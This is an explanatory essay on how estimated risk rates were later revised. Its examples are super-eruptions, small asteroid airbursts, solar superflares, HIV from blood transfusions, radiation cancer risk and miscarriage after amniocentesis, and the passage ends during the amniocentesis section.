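A super-eruption throws out at least a trillion tonnes of material, over 150 times as much as Mount Pinatubo did in 1991. That gives it a magnitude of 8 or more, since magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of the erupted mass in kilograms, minus 7. The largest in the past 100,000 years was Toba in Indonesia, which reached magnitude 9.1 about 73,000 years ago.

Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer (2004), in *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth*, listed 42 such eruptions from the past 36 million years. Their estimated rate ranged from a minimum of about 1.4 per million years, or one every 714,000 years, to one every 45,000 years. In 2018, Rougier and colleagues estimated one every 17,000 years, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000. The 2018 rate is 2.6 to 42 times the 2004 rate, depending on which end of the 2004 range one uses. The two ranges overlap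 slightly, so they do not strictly contradict each other.

Much of the difference comes from under-recording, which means that some past events are missing from the record, so a simple count understates their rate. Suppose that eruptions of a certain size happen every 100 years on average. People wrote down all ten from the past 1,000 years, but geologists have found only ten of the 90 from the 9,000 years before. Counting over the whole 10,000 years gives one eruption per 500 years, a rate five times too low. Counting over only the past 1,000 years gives the right rate, but from just ten events.

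Rougier and colleagues looked for this problem in a database of 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years. For each range of sizes, they plotted the running total of eruptions against time. A complete record with a constant rate would give a straight line, but the lines get much steeper towards the present. They judged by eye where each line began to bend and discarded everything older. Most of the records they kept are from the past 2,000 years. Eruptions of magnitude 7.5 or more are too rare for such a short period, so for these they used the full 100,000 years and allowed for missing events.

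They also corrected for rounding, which can bias a rate in either direction. For 163 eruptions, the database had only a whole-number score from an older scale. It listed an eruption with a score of 6, for example, as magnitude 6.0, although that score covers magnitudes from 6.0 to 6.9. This made the eruptions look smaller than they probably were and lowered the estimated rate of large eruptions.

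Many of the other magnitudes were also whole numbers, probably because volcanologists had rounded them to the nearest one. Such rounding has the opposite effect if analysts count every eruption listed at magnitude 7 or above, because eruptions between 6.5 and 7 are rounded up into the count and none drop out. If eruptions become ten times rarer with each step in magnitude and every magnitude is rounded, the rate comes out about three times too high. Rougier and colleagues avoided most of this error by grouping eruptions into ranges such as 6.5 to 7.5, so an eruption rounded to 7 stays in the same group.

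The corrections did not raise every rate. The table compares their return periods with the earlier estimates they list.

| Magnitude at least | Earlier estimates (years) | Rougier and colleagues (years) | 95% interval (years) | Revision factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6–10 | 14 | 11–17 | 0.4–0.7 |
| 6 | 35–200 | 110 | 80–170 | 0.3–1.8 |
| 7 | 370–2,000 | 1,200 | 680–2,100 | 0.3–1.7 |
| 8 | 45,000–714,000 | 17,000 | 5,200–48,000 | 2.6–42 |

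Eruptions of magnitude 5 became rarer than in any of the earlier estimates, and only super-eruptions became clearly more frequent.

The new rate for super-eruptions depends heavily on data from smaller eruptions. Rougier and colleagues fitted one smooth curve, with a maximum magnitude of 9.3, to eruptions of all sizes and used its value at magnitude 8. They argue that the curve should be smooth because it averages over many volcanoes, so the peculiarities of any one volcano mostly disappear. They acknowledge that a smooth curve would not be appropriate if super-eruptions had a fundamentally different mechanism from smaller ones.

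The database contains fewer large eruptions than the new estimate implies. It has four of magnitude 7.5 to 8.5 in the past 100,000 years, plus Toba, or one per 20,000 years. The new estimate has eruptions of magnitude 8 alone happening more often than that. It can be right only if the record is missing several very large eruptions or understates the size of some known ones. Rougier and colleagues think that about eight are missing from the 7.5 to 8.5 range, which they admit "seems high". They also note that geologists often underestimate volumes. When researchers included the material that had fallen back into the crater of Santorini in Greece, that eruption's magnitude rose from 7.1 to 7.3.

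Over longer periods the gap is much wider. One super-eruption every 17,000 years would make about 2,100 in 36 million years, so the 42 that Mason and colleagues listed would be only 2% of them. Erosion and burial have destroyed or hidden many old deposits, but the rate may also have changed. The older list includes two periods of unusually intense volcanic activity, so Rougier and colleagues doubt that its average rate applies today.

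There is good evidence that the 2004 minimum was too low, since missing deposits can only reduce a count. The evidence for the specific figure of 17,000 years is weaker. Geologists could test that figure by looking for the missing eruptions. If they kept finding none, the smooth curve would be hard to defend.

Rougier and colleagues also question whether it is cost-effective for a country to reduce another risk below 1 in 17,000 per year if the harm would be much smaller than that of a super-eruption somewhere in the world. The super-eruption rate alone doesn't justify that doubt, because a cheap way to prevent a small disaster can be worth paying for even when a larger one is more likely and nobody can prevent it.

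### Asteroids tens of metres wide

On 15 February 2013, an asteroid about 19 metres wide exploded in the air near Chelyabinsk, Russia, with the energy of about 500 kilotons of TNT. The blast broke thousands of windows and injured about 1,600 people, mostly through flying glass, but killed nobody.

Astronomers usually estimate how often asteroids hit Earth from telescope surveys. They count the asteroids near Earth's orbit, correct for those they have missed, and multiply by the average chance that any one of them hits Earth in a given year, about two in a billion. The correction is very large for small asteroids, because by 2013 surveys had found only about 500 of an estimated 20 million or so near-Earth asteroids between 10 and 20 metres wide.

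In *A 500-kiloton airburst over Chelyabinsk and an enhanced hazard from small impactors*, Brown, Assink and colleagues (2013) counted airbursts instead. American military satellites detect the flash of an asteroid burning up in the atmosphere, and ground stations pick up its very low-pitched sound. Over about 20 years, these sensors had recorded 58 airbursts of more than one kiloton. The airburst rate matched the telescope estimate for objects less than 5 metres wide, but was about ten times higher for objects 15 to 30 metres wide.

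Brown and colleagues fitted a curve to the airbursts that puts the yearly number above E kilotons at 3.31 × E^(−0.68). This gives an explosion as large as Chelyabinsk about every 20 years. The telescope estimate gave only a 13% chance of one in any 20-year period, which implies an average gap of about 145 years.

A single event with a 13% chance is weak evidence. Brown and colleagues added two more unlikely events. Sound sensors had detected a probable explosion of about 1,500 kilotons in 1963, which had a 3% chance of occurring during that 14-year survey. The 1908 explosion over Tunguska in Siberia had a 2 to 10% chance of occurring within a century. Multiplying the three probabilities gives less than 1 in 2,500, but this overstates the evidence, since scientists pay attention to Tunguska because it happened. Brown and colleagues also urged caution about such small numbers.

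The later evidence is much stronger, at least for somewhat smaller objects. In 2022 the US Space Force released decades of previously classified satellite data. *Decameter-sized Earth impactors* (Chow and Brown, 2025) uses these data to identify 14 impacts by objects more than about 7.5 metres wide between 1994 and 2024, or about one every two years. Telescope surveys imply one every 20 to 40 years. Even at one every 20 years, the Poisson chance of 14 or more impacts in 30 years is about one in a billion. Chance can no longer explain the gap, so at least one of the two methods must contain a systematic error.

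Chow and Brown considered several possible errors:

- **Energy.** If the satellites overstated the energy of each explosion, the objects would be smaller and therefore less surprising. But closing a tenfold gap would require energies 13 to 30 times too high, and comparisons with weather satellites agree to much better than a factor of two.
- **Brightness.** Astronomers infer an asteroid's size from its brightness, so they would underestimate the size of dark asteroids. To close the gap, small asteroids would have to reflect about a fifth as much light as assumed, or less. Earlier studies found no change in reflectivity with size down to about 10 metres.
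- **Recent break-up.** If Earth's or another planet's gravity had recently torn a larger asteroid apart, its fragments could be hitting Earth unusually often. They would also have similar orbits. Chow and Brown compared the 14 orbits with each other and with those of 295 asteroids seen by telescope, and found no matching pair.
- **Older break-ups.** Fragments from these would no longer share an orbit, but more of them than expected would make their closest approach to the Sun near the orbits of Venus or Earth. Chow and Brown found no significant excess.

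The two tests for break-ups are inconclusive. The satellites measure an object's direction poorly, with errors of up to 92 degrees in a comparison of 18 smaller fireballs, and some researchers think orbits near Earth become unrecognisable within about 1,000 years. Fourteen objects are also too few to reveal a modest excess.

In September 2026, Cheng and Scolnic's *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* converted 12 sets of observations from Earth, the Moon, Mars and Jupiter into impact rates for objects more than 10 metres wide. Their model gave one such impact on Earth every 30 years. The four sets of Earth observations gave rates 2.2 to 21 times higher than the model's, and Chow and Brown's satellite record gave a rate 6.6 times higher, or about one impact every four and a half years.

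The observed rates were also higher than the modelled ones on the other three bodies, but this adds little support. The lunar observations mostly record impacts by objects a few centimetres wide, and extrapolating them to 10 metres requires an assumption about how quickly impacts become rarer across a thousandfold range of sizes. The resulting rates for the Moon differ by nearly a factor of 100.

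Cheng and Scolnic's preferred explanation for Earth is that the model leaves out some comets. Six of the 14 objects in the satellite record had orbits on the border between those of asteroids and comets. Adding comets whose orbits Jupiter's gravity controls raised the modelled rate by 50%. They describe this as closing half the gap, but it reduces the ratio only from 6.6 to 4.4, so most of the gap remains. They also considered the Taurids, a debris stream that may occasionally bring swarms of larger objects to Earth, but none of the Earth fireballs they checked fell within the estimated swarm periods.

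A higher impact rate raises the risk to people by a smaller factor, because Brown and colleagues also found that scientists had overstated the damage from each impact. The usual method treats an airburst like a nuclear explosion at a single point, but the Chelyabinsk asteroid released its energy along a path many kilometres long. Brown and colleagues used broken windows to estimate the pressure wave in the city, and it was weaker than the nuclear formulas predicted. They did not calculate the net effect on risk, but they concluded that small asteroids account for a larger share of the remaining impact risk than scientists had thought.

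### Solar superflares

A solar flare is a sudden release of magnetic energy on the Sun. Large flares can disrupt radio communication and often come with eruptions of charged particles that endanger satellites and astronauts. The most powerful well-measured flare, in October 2003, released about 7 × 10^32 erg (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule). Astronomers call much larger flares superflares. The estimates below are for superflares above 10^34 erg, at least 14 times the energy of the 2003 flare.

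Scientists have observed solar flares for less than two centuries, which is too short to measure how often superflares occur, but they can watch many similar stars at once. In *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century*, Vasilyev, Reinhold and colleagues (2024) analysed four years of brightness measurements from the Kepler space telescope, covering 56,450 Sun-like stars and about 220,000 years of combined stellar activity. They found 2,889 flares on 2,527 of the stars. Flares above 10^34 erg happened about once every 116 years per star.

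Earlier estimates from the same telescope were very different. The table, from *Linking Solar Magnetism, Extreme Solar Particle Events and Stellar Superflares* (Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin, 2026), gives the rate from five studies. The last row covers only the stars most like the Sun, which rotates about once every 25 days.

| Year of study | Rotation period of the stars (days) | Stars | Flares found | Average gap between flares above 10^34 erg (years) |
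|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 10 or more | 14,000 | 14 | 800 |
| 2013 | 10 or more | 14,325 | 44 | 800 |
| 2015 | 10–20 | 1,547 | 187 | 500 |
| 2021 | 20–40 | 1,641 | 26 | 6,000 |
| 2024 | 20–30 | 5,959 | 238 | 130 |

The estimated rate of solar superflares fell by a factor of 12 between 2015 and 2021 and then rose by a factor of 46. It fell because astronomers restricted the sample to slowly rotating stars. This excluded young stars, which rotate quickly and flare often.

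Vasilyev and colleagues attribute the rise to better detection and a broader choice of stars. Kepler's pixels are so coarse that a flare on a faint neighbour can appear to come from the star under study. Some earlier teams therefore discarded the roughly 70% of Sun-like stars that had neighbours, and counted only strong flares. Vasilyev and colleagues kept these stars and used the images to locate each flare within a pixel, so they could also accept weaker flares. They also included stars with unknown rotation periods, because earlier teams had assumed these stars were inactive.

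That last change can't explain the factor of 46, because every star in the last two rows of the table has a known rotation period. The raw counts for those rows differ by a factor of only 2.5, with one flare per 250 years of stellar activity in the 2021 study and one per 100 years in the 2024 study. The remaining factor of about 18 must come from the share of flares that each team placed above 10^34 erg and from any corrections for missed flares. Disagreement over flare energies may therefore matter more than the choice of stars.

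### Whether the stars are like the Sun

Even if the stellar rate is right, it applies to the Sun only if the Sun is typical of the stars in the sample. Herbst, Amazo-Gómez and Papaioannou (2025), in *Comparing the Sun to Sun-like stars*, examined the 265 flaring stars in the 2021 study. Dark spots and bright patches called faculae both change a star's brightness as it rotates. Faculae have the larger effect on the Sun today, while spots usually dominate on more active stars. Spots dominated in 44 of the 48 stars with a clear enough signal. Only one of the 265 matched the Sun in its faculae, size, temperature and rotation, and its single recorded flare released 5.5 × 10^33 erg, below the threshold used here.

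This is a serious problem for the 2021 sample, but Herbst and colleagues had not yet tested the 2024 one. Their method also works best on stars with strong, regular changes in brightness, which tend to be more active than the Sun, so it would miss many of the Sun's closest counterparts. Vasilyev and colleagues defend their broader sample on similar grounds. If the Sun were one of Kepler's stars, a standard method would find its correct rotation period only about 3% of the time.

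Gonzalez (2025), in *Placing the Solar System in its Astrophysical Context*, lists a low superflare rate among the Sun's unusual properties, along with slow rotation and steady brightness. Vasilyev and colleagues had partly addressed this objection by selecting stars that matched the Sun's rotation and variability, which barely changed the rate. But they acknowledge that flaring stars may differ from the others in some unmeasured way. About 30% of flaring stars are known to have a companion star, which could be the source of some flares. Removing 30% of the flares would still leave a rate of about one every 165 years.

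The flare counts suggest that some stars flare more often than others. If every star had the same rate, the 2,889 flares would fall on about 2,816 different stars, and about 73 would be repeats on stars that had already flared. Vasilyev and colleagues found 362 repeats, five times as many. The counts would fit almost exactly if a fifth of the stars flared at five times the average rate and the rest never flared. Other mixtures would also fit, and flares may instead come in clusters on the same star. But an average of one superflare per century is compatible with a large share of stars having none, and the Sun could be one of them.

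### Evidence from the Sun itself

Small solar flares are common enough to count, and Vasilyev and colleagues extrapolated from the distribution of these flares to higher energies. They estimated that a flare between 10^34 and 10^35 erg occurs about once every 240 years, within a factor of two of the stellar rate. They took the agreement as a sign that the same process causes solar and stellar flares.

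Another extrapolation, based on the X-rays from about 600 of the Sun's stronger flares, implied a gap of at least a million years between superflares. Vasilyev and colleagues, who describe it in their 2026 review, argue that the two results are not directly comparable, because X-rays are only a small part of a flare's energy and 50 years of data from one star is a short record. Still, two extrapolations from the same star differ by a factor of more than 4,000.

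Flares of intermediate size offer a rough check. The line that gives one superflare every 240 years also gives a flare above 10^33 erg about once every nine years, or six or seven in the roughly 60 years of the space age. But the largest on record released 7 × 10^32 erg. The Poisson chance of none is about 0.2%, which suggests that large flares become rarer more quickly than the line implies. However, this check depends on uncertain energy measurements. If they understated the energy of the largest flares by a factor of two, the chance would rise to about 9%, and published energies for the 1859 flare differ by more than a factor of ten.

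Tree rings and ice cores preserve a much longer record. When a burst of high-energy particles from the Sun hits the atmosphere, it creates radioactive atoms such as carbon-14, which end up in wood and ice. The 2026 review lists seven confirmed bursts and two possible ones in about 15,000 years. If the Sun produced a superflare every 116 years, there would have been about 130 in that time, and at most 7% of them could have caused a detectable burst.

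Superflares may be possible without strong particle storms. The strongest particle storms of recent decades did not come from the strongest flares, and the flare of 1859 left no detectable trace in the ice or wood. Magnetic fields above a very large flare might also stop most of the particles from escaping. But if so, the absence of particle storms would not be evidence against a high superflare rate, and the long record would be nearly useless for testing that rate.

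### How secure the new rates are

The increase in the estimated super-eruption rate corrected a bias already known to make the estimate too low. Mason and colleagues had called their figure a minimum, and nobody argues that geologists have found every old deposit. New discoveries may change the estimated return period from 17,000 years, but probably not back to 714,000.

The other two revisions rest on methods that still give different results. For asteroids about 10 metres wide, the airburst rate is more believable than the telescope rate because it comes from counting impacts, while the telescope rate depends on a huge correction for undetected asteroids. For objects as large as those at Chelyabinsk and Tunguska, there are still too few recorded airbursts to be confident of a tenfold increase.

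Of the three rates, the superflare rate is the least secure as an estimate for the Sun. It may well be right as an average over Kepler's stars, but the estimate has moved both up and down by more than a factor of ten since 2015. Herbst and colleagues plan to repeat their comparison on the 2024 sample, which could show how many of its flaring stars resemble the Sun.

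## Medical risks: donated blood, radiation and prenatal tests

Medical risks are easier to check than superflare rates because doctors can follow the people exposed and count how many are harmed. Even so, estimates of three much-studied risks later changed a lot. The risk of AIDS from a blood transfusion was roughly 1,000 to 2,000 times higher than American blood banks said in 1983. The estimated cancer risk from radiation rose three- or fourfold around 1990. The estimated risk of miscarriage from amniocentesis, a prenatal test, has fallen by a factor of three to ten since 1986.

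### HIV in donated blood

The first reports of AIDS appeared in 1981. Scientists did not show until 1984 that it was caused by HIV, a virus that spreads through sex and blood, and blood banks had no test for the virus until March 1985. On 22 June 1983, the American Red Cross and two associations of blood banks said jointly that the risk of AIDS from a transfusion was "on the order of one case per million patients transfused", according to *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995), an Institute of Medicine inquiry requested by the US government. They were arguing against letting patients choose friends and relatives as donors, because this burdened blood banks and they believed it was no safer.

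The one-in-a-million figure probably came from dividing two numbers in a January 1983 statement by the same three organisations, which is included in the National Academies' *Key Documents Provided to the Committee*. They noted fewer than 10 AIDS cases possibly linked to transfusion and about 10 million transfusions a year.

That division compares all the cases reported so far with a single year of transfusions, and it counts each transfusion as a separate patient, although many patients receive several units of blood. These obvious faults could change the answer by a factor of a few. The delay between infection and illness caused a much larger error.

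### How a long incubation period hides cases

Without treatment, an adult with HIV typically stays well for about ten years but can infect others throughout. A count of AIDS cases leaves out every infected person who is still well. Suppose people fall ill exactly five years after infection and new infections double every year. This year's AIDS cases then come from the infections of five years ago, when there were 1/32 as many new infections as now. A Red Cross official wrote in February 1983 that AIDS cases had been doubling about every six months. If infections also double that fast, the fraction is about 1/1,000.

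Rapid growth also makes the incubation period itself look too short. Most infections are recent, so most of the patients who have already fallen ill are those in whom the disease developed unusually fast. If f(t) is the true share of people who fall ill t years after infection, and infections double every d years, the share among the cases seen so far is proportional to

f(t) × 2^(−t/d).

With infections doubling every year, doctors would see a six-year incubation only 1/16 as often as a two-year one, even if both were equally common. The longest known interval kept growing for this reason, as the table shows.

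| Date | Time from infection to illness or diagnosis |
|---|---|
| January 1983 | 4 to 17 months |
| March 1983 | 2 months to 2 years |
| January 1984 | 15 to 57 months |
| November 1984 | 4 to 62 months |
| August 1985 | 4 to 84 months |

The January 1984 figures come from *Acquired immunodeficiency syndrome (AIDS) associated with transfusions* (1984), which described 18 patients with a median interval of 27.5 months between transfusion and illness. It included only patients who had received blood in the five years before they fell ill, so it could hardly have found incubation periods longer than five years. In 1983, many officials deciding on blood safety assumed an incubation period of about one year, and two or three at most.

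Many transfusion patients also died before AIDS could develop. About half of transfusion recipients die within six months, mostly from the illness or injury that made the transfusion necessary.

People with haemophilia, whose blood doesn't clot properly, show most clearly how many HIV infections a count of AIDS cases can miss. By October 1984 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, knew of 52 AIDS cases among them. Once an HIV test existed, the CDC estimated that about 9,465 of the country's 15,500 haemophilia patients had the virus. Most had probably caught it by late 1984, so there were up to 180 infections for each known AIDS case.

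Their risk was so high because manufacturers made the clotting medicine from the pooled plasma of 1,000 to 20,000 or more donors. In 1985, 0.04% of ordinary blood donations tested positive for HIV. If the same share of plasma donors had the virus, a pool of 1,000 would have had a 33% chance of including at least one infected donor, and a pool of 20,000 would almost certainly have included several. Yet in July 1983 the director of the blood products division at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summarised its advisers' view of the risk from a single batch as "very, very small if it exists".

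### Reconstructing the transfusion risk

The CDC later estimated that 7,200people caught HIV from transfusions in 1984, the last full year before testing, or one per 2,500 units. It multiplied the roughly 18 million units of blood and blood components that patients received that year by 0.04%, the share of donations that tested positive in 1985. The CDC assumed that the share of infected donations was the same in both years, that every infected unit passed on the virus, and that each went to a different patient.

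Patients received an average of 5.4 units each, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *HIV Infection via Transfusion* (1989), so the risk per patient was about 1 in 460, more than 2,000 times the blood banks' figure. However, the blood banks were estimating AIDS cases, and the CDC assumed that 60% of infected patients died of their original condition before developing AIDS. Counting only the 2,900 survivors gives a risk of about 1 in 1,150, nearly 900 times the blood banks' figure.

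Reported AIDS cases support a large revision without any assumptions about donors. According to the US General Accounting Office (GAO), doctors had reported 714 AIDS cases by June 1992 in people who had received transfusions in 1984. That is about 1 in 4,700 patients, which is more than 200 times the blood banks' figure. The count leaves out infected people who had not yet fallen ill. In early January 1984, the CDC knew of only 31 such cases from all transfusions since 1978.

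The risk was much higher in San Francisco. In 1991 researchers published estimates of the risk for each of the seven years before testing began. They combined the donation histories of people who later tested positive, estimates of how common HIV had been among the city's gay and bisexual men, and follow-up of patients who had received infected blood. The estimated risk rose from the first infection in 1978 to about 1.1% per unit in late 1982. A patient who received 5.4 units then had about a 6% chance of infection. Over the whole period, roughly 2,135 patients in the region caught the virus.

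Dividing 6% by one in a million gives a revision factor of about 60,000, which isn't a fair measure of the error because the blood banks were stating a national average, and did so after the risk in San Francisco had peaked and begun to fall as blood banks asked people at high risk not to donate. The national figures are a better measure. There is no serious doubt that the error was large, since Chamberland, of the CDC, reports that unscreened blood and blood components had caused nearly 9,000 American AIDS cases by the end of 1999.

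### Decisions that relied on the low estimate

On 4 January 1983 the CDC held a meeting in Atlanta to persuade blood banks to screen donors. Its scientists wanted donors to answer questions about their sexual behaviour. They also proposed an indirect blood test for an antibody that people have after a hepatitis B infection, because they had found this antibody in about 90% of AIDS patients. Published studies suggested that the test would catch only 25 to 40% of infectious donors. But the Institute of Medicine points out that these studies measured the antibody in high-risk groups, such as gay men, most of whom did not have HIV.

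The meeting ended without agreement. Blood banks expected to lose about 5% of their volunteer donors if they used the hepatitis test, and they feared shortages. They also thought it wrong to ask donors about their sex lives, and gay groups objected that the questions were discriminatory. One plasma company, Alpha Therapeutic, had already begun asking them the month before the meeting. In December 1983 the FDA's advisers considered the hepatitis test again and did not recommend it.

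At a risk of one in a million, the test looked like very poor value. It cost about $3, so testing some 14 million donations a year would have cost about $42 million, plus the cost of replacing discarded blood. In 1985 the CDC found the hepatitis antibody in 62% of the donors it had traced from transfusion cases. At that rate, if the true risk had been one in a million patients, the test would have prevented two of about three AIDS cases a year, at around $20 million each. With 7,200 infections a year, it would have prevented about 4,500, at less than $10,000 each.

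Officials did not have the 62% figure in 1983, and they had reasons other than cost to hesitate. But the Institute of Medicine found that many accepted the low estimate "with little question". It also concluded that they would have had to acknowledge a much higher risk if they had known how long people could carry the virus without symptoms.

Nobody could have measured the incubation period in 1983, but there was evidence that it might be long. In December 1982 the CDC reported the case of a baby who had received blood from a donor who was healthy at the time, and warned that the incubation period could be "relatively long". The blood banks' January statement also mentioned a long incubation period. Later that month Joseph Bove, who chaired one association's committee on diseases spread by transfusion, told its board he had little doubt that more cases would surface. The Red Cross official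 who noted the six-month doubling time also recorded that estimates of the incubation period ranged from 7 months to 7 years.

These last two figures were enough to show that the count was almost useless as a measure of the current risk. If cases double every six months, an incubation period of three years means 64 infections for every illness, and one of seven years means more than 16,000. Officials could not have worked out the risk from so wide a range, but they could have seen that one in a million was close to the lowest figure they could defend.

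### The risk after screening

Testing made blood much safer. GAO reports that AIDS cases fell to 288 among patients who received blood in 1985 and to fewer than 20 among those who received it in each year from 1986. Some patients infected in the later years would not yet have developed AIDS by 1992, but the drop is too sudden for that delay to explain. NEJM Journal Watch reported a risk of 1 in 153,000 per unit in 1987, or 1 in 28,000 per patient. The Los Angeles Times' *Risk of Getting HIV From Blood Transfusion* (1996) put the risk at 2 in a million. If that figure is per unit, as such estimates usually are, the risk for a patient who received 5.4 units was about 1 in 90,000 after a decade of testing, still about ten times what the blood banks had claimed before there was a test.

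The newer estimates avoid the problem of incubation because they start from infected donors rather than sick patients. The first HIV tests detected antibodies, which take six to eight weeks to appear, so they missed donors in the first weeks of infection. Researchers can estimate how often donors catch HIV by counting those who test negative at one donation and positive at a later one. If 1 in 60,000 donors catches the virus each year and the test misses it for six weeks, about 1 in 520,000 donations will be infected but test negative. Blood banks couldn't make this calculation in 1983 because they didn't know the virus or how long a test would miss it.

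### Radiation doses in Hiroshima and Nagasaki

For radiation, the risk rate is the extra chance of dying of cancer per unit of dose. Dose is usually measured in sieverts, which account for the greater harm some kinds of radiation do. Most people receive 2 or 3 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year from natural sources.

Most of the evidence on radiation risk comes from survivors of the 1945 atomic bombs, whom researchers have followed since 1950. *Long-term Radiation-Related Health Effects in a Unique Human Population* (2011) attributes the reliability of the results to this long follow-up, health examinations of some survivors every two years, and careful reconstruction of each person's dose. In 1977 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, estimated the risk of fatal cancer at about 1.25% per sievert. In 1990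 it raised this to 5% for the general public and 4% for workers, so the revision factors are 4 and 3.2.

One cause was a change in the estimated doses. Survivors had not worn radiation meters, so physicists had to calculate how much radiation each bomb gave off, how much the air absorbed, and how much the walls and terrain around each person blocked. In 1986 new calculations replaced those from 1965 and greatly reduced the estimated neutron dose in Hiroshima, where analysts had blamed neutrons for many of the cancers. The number of cancers stayed the same, so analysts had to attribute more of them to gamma rays.

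Suppose 1,000 people are each thought to have received 1 sievert of radiation, and 50 of them died of cancers they would not otherwise have had. The estimated risk is then 5% per sievert. If the true dose was half a sievert, the same 50 deaths imply a risk of 10% per sievert, even though the danger to those people was the same.

*The effect of changes in dosimetry on cancer mortality risk estimates* (1988) applied the old and new doses to the same deaths. The new doses raised the estimated risk by 75 to 85%, measured against the total radiation that reached each person's body. For the dose to internal organs, the increase depends on how harmful neutrons are assumed to be relative to gamma rays. The factor of about 1.8 from the new doses is well short of the total increase, so longer follow-up and new methods of analysis must together account for roughly another factor of two.

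### Longer follow-up and projection over a lifetime

The US Committee on the Biological Effects of Ionizing Radiations had 14 more years of data on deaths for its 1990 review than for its 1980 report. The extra years mattered most for people exposed as children. A survivor who was five in 1945 was only 50 in 1990, and most cancer deaths happen later in life. Researchers therefore had to project the risk over the rest of the survivors' lives, and the two main ways of doing this gave very different estimates.

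In an additive model, a radiation dose adds a fixed number of cancer deaths each year, while in a relative model it raises the ordinary cancer death rate by a fixed percentage. Suppose the ordinary rate is 1 death per 1,000 people a year at age 50 and 10 per 1,000 at age 75, and exposure raises the rate at 50 by 10%. Both models give 0.1 extra deaths per 1,000 at age 50. At 75, the additive model still gives 0.1, but the relative model gives 1.0.

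The two models can fit the same data for decades because their predictions diverge only as the survivors age. By the late 1980s, the relative model fitted the deaths better. Longer follow-up raised the estimate both by adding cancers to the count and by showing that analysts should expect many more in old age. These effects are hard to separate because most of the evidence for the relative model came from the additional years.

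As with HIV, the harm from radiation appeared long after the exposure. But the researchers knew about the delay, stated which projection they used and kept following the survivors. Their estimate was off by a factor of 3 or 4, while the blood banks' estimate was off by a factor of about 1,000.

### The change in limits for workers

The ICRP responded in 1990 by cutting its recommended limit for workers from 50 millisieverts a year to an average of 20 over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year. A worker who received the old maximum for 45 years would accumulate 2.25 sieverts. The chance of a fatal cancer from that dose was 2.8% under the old risk estimate and 9% under the new one. Under the new limit, the 45-year dose falls to 0.9 sieverts and the risk to 3.6%. The cut therefore brought the risk close to the level the ICRP thought it had accepted under the old limit. Few workers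 come near these lifetime doses. The United States kept its limit of 50 millisieverts a year.

### Later evidence on radiation

The estimated doses changed again in 2002, and the National Academies used the new values in their next major review. This time the estimated risk per unit dose fell by only about 8%. The 1986 calculations had already corrected most of the error in the neutron doses.

Random errors in individual doses also make high doses look less dangerous than they are. Some survivors have a high recorded dose only because of a mistake about where they were standing, and their cancer rate reflects their lower true dose. Later analysts estimated that such errors typically lowered the calculated risk by 15 to 30%. When they also corrected for wrong diagnoses on death certificates, the estimated lifetime risk of cancers other than leukaemia rose by about 40% for men and 24% for women.

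Small doses are the hardest to study because at 0.1 sieverts, cancer rates are only about 5% higher than normal, a difference that smoking or other habits could easily produce. According to *The carcinogenic risks of low-LET and high-LET ionizing radiations*, the survivors' deaths from cancers other than leukaemia fit a straight line at doses up to 3 grays (for gamma rays, a gray is about the same as a sievert). Regulators generally use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that this line continues down to zero. In 1990 the ICRP halved the risk it had calculated from the survivors, because workers receive their doses slowly and most survivors received theirs in an instant.

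A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States tested both assumptions. The workers' death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% range of 27 to 77%. The survivors' increase of 5% at 0.1 sieverts corresponds to about 50% per sievert, so slow exposure did not appear to be any safer. The rate also rose with dose among workers who received less than 0.1 grays in total, if anything more steeply. The workers and survivors differ in age, diet and other ways, so the close match is partly luck. But the result makes it harder to argue that the current risk estimate is much too high.

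In May 2025 a presidential order told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model. If regulators assumed that doses below 0.1 sieverts were harmless, the official risk for nearly all radiation workers would fall to zero. That revision would reflect a change of model rather than new data on cancer, and the largest recent study of workers suggests that such doses do carry some risk.

### Miscarriage after amniocentesis

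In amniocentesis, a doctor draws fluid from around the fetus with a needle, usually at about 16 weeks of pregnancy or soon after, to test for genetic disorders such as Down syndrome. The needle can cause a miscarriage, but some of the women would have miscarried anyway. Nobody can tell which miscarriages the needle caused, so researchers estimate the risk as the difference between the miscarriage rates with and without the procedure.

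Tabor, Philip and colleagues (1986), in *Randomised controlled trial of genetic amniocentesis in 4606 low-risk women*, randomly assigned women aged 25 to 34 to amniocentesis or to an ultrasound scan alone. Miscarriage rates were 1.7% with amniocentesis and 0.7% without, a difference of 1 percentage point. Each group had about 2,300 women, so these rates represent roughly 39 and 16 miscarriages. The Canadian guidance *Periodic health examination, 1996 update* (1996) still gave a difference of 1 percentage point, with a 95% range of 0.3 to 1.5.

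More recent estimates are much lower. Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, put the added risk at about 0.1% in 2015 and about 0.3% in 2019. The revision factors are 0.1 and 0.3, so doctors had been overstating the risk.

### How the comparison group changes the answer

Tabor and colleagues assigned women at random to have amniocentesis or not, so the two groups should have had the same underlying risk of miscarriage. Most later studies instead compared women who had chosen amniocentesis with women who had not. Women usually choose it because they are older or because a screening test has suggested a problem with the fetus, and miscarriage is more likely in both cases even without amniocentesis.

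Suppose that 0.9% of women with a worrying screening result would miscarry without amniocentesis, compared with 0.6% of other pregnant women, and that the procedure adds 0.1 percentage points. Comparing women who had amniocentesis with all other pregnant women gives miscarriage rates of 1.0% and 0.6%, an apparent added risk of 0.4 percentage points. Comparing them only with women who had similar screening results but declined amniocentesis gives the correct added risk of 0.1 percentage points.

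The comparison can also make amniocentesis look too safe. Some women end the pregnancy after learning that the fetus has a serious disorder. Many of those pregnancies would have ended in miscarriage but are not counted, while miscarriages of similar pregnancies in the comparison group are. The starting date also matters, because a woman can have amniocentesis at 16 weeks only if she is still pregnant. If researchers count the comparison group's miscarriages from 12 weeks, they include early losses that the amniocentesis group could not have had.

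When the 2019 meta-analysis included only studies in which both groups had a similar risk of chromosomal disorders, its estimate fell from 0.3% to about 0.1%, in line with the 2015 result. The range around the lower figure included zero. Most of the apparent disagreement between the two meta-analyses therefore came from which women they used for comparison.

### Whether amniocentesis became safer

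The 1986 trial assigned participants to groups at random, so different comparison groups can't explain its high figure, but chance may explain part of it. A trial of that size would find a difference of at least 1 percentage point about one time in 70 if the true added risk were 0.3%, and about one time in 400 if it were 0.1%.

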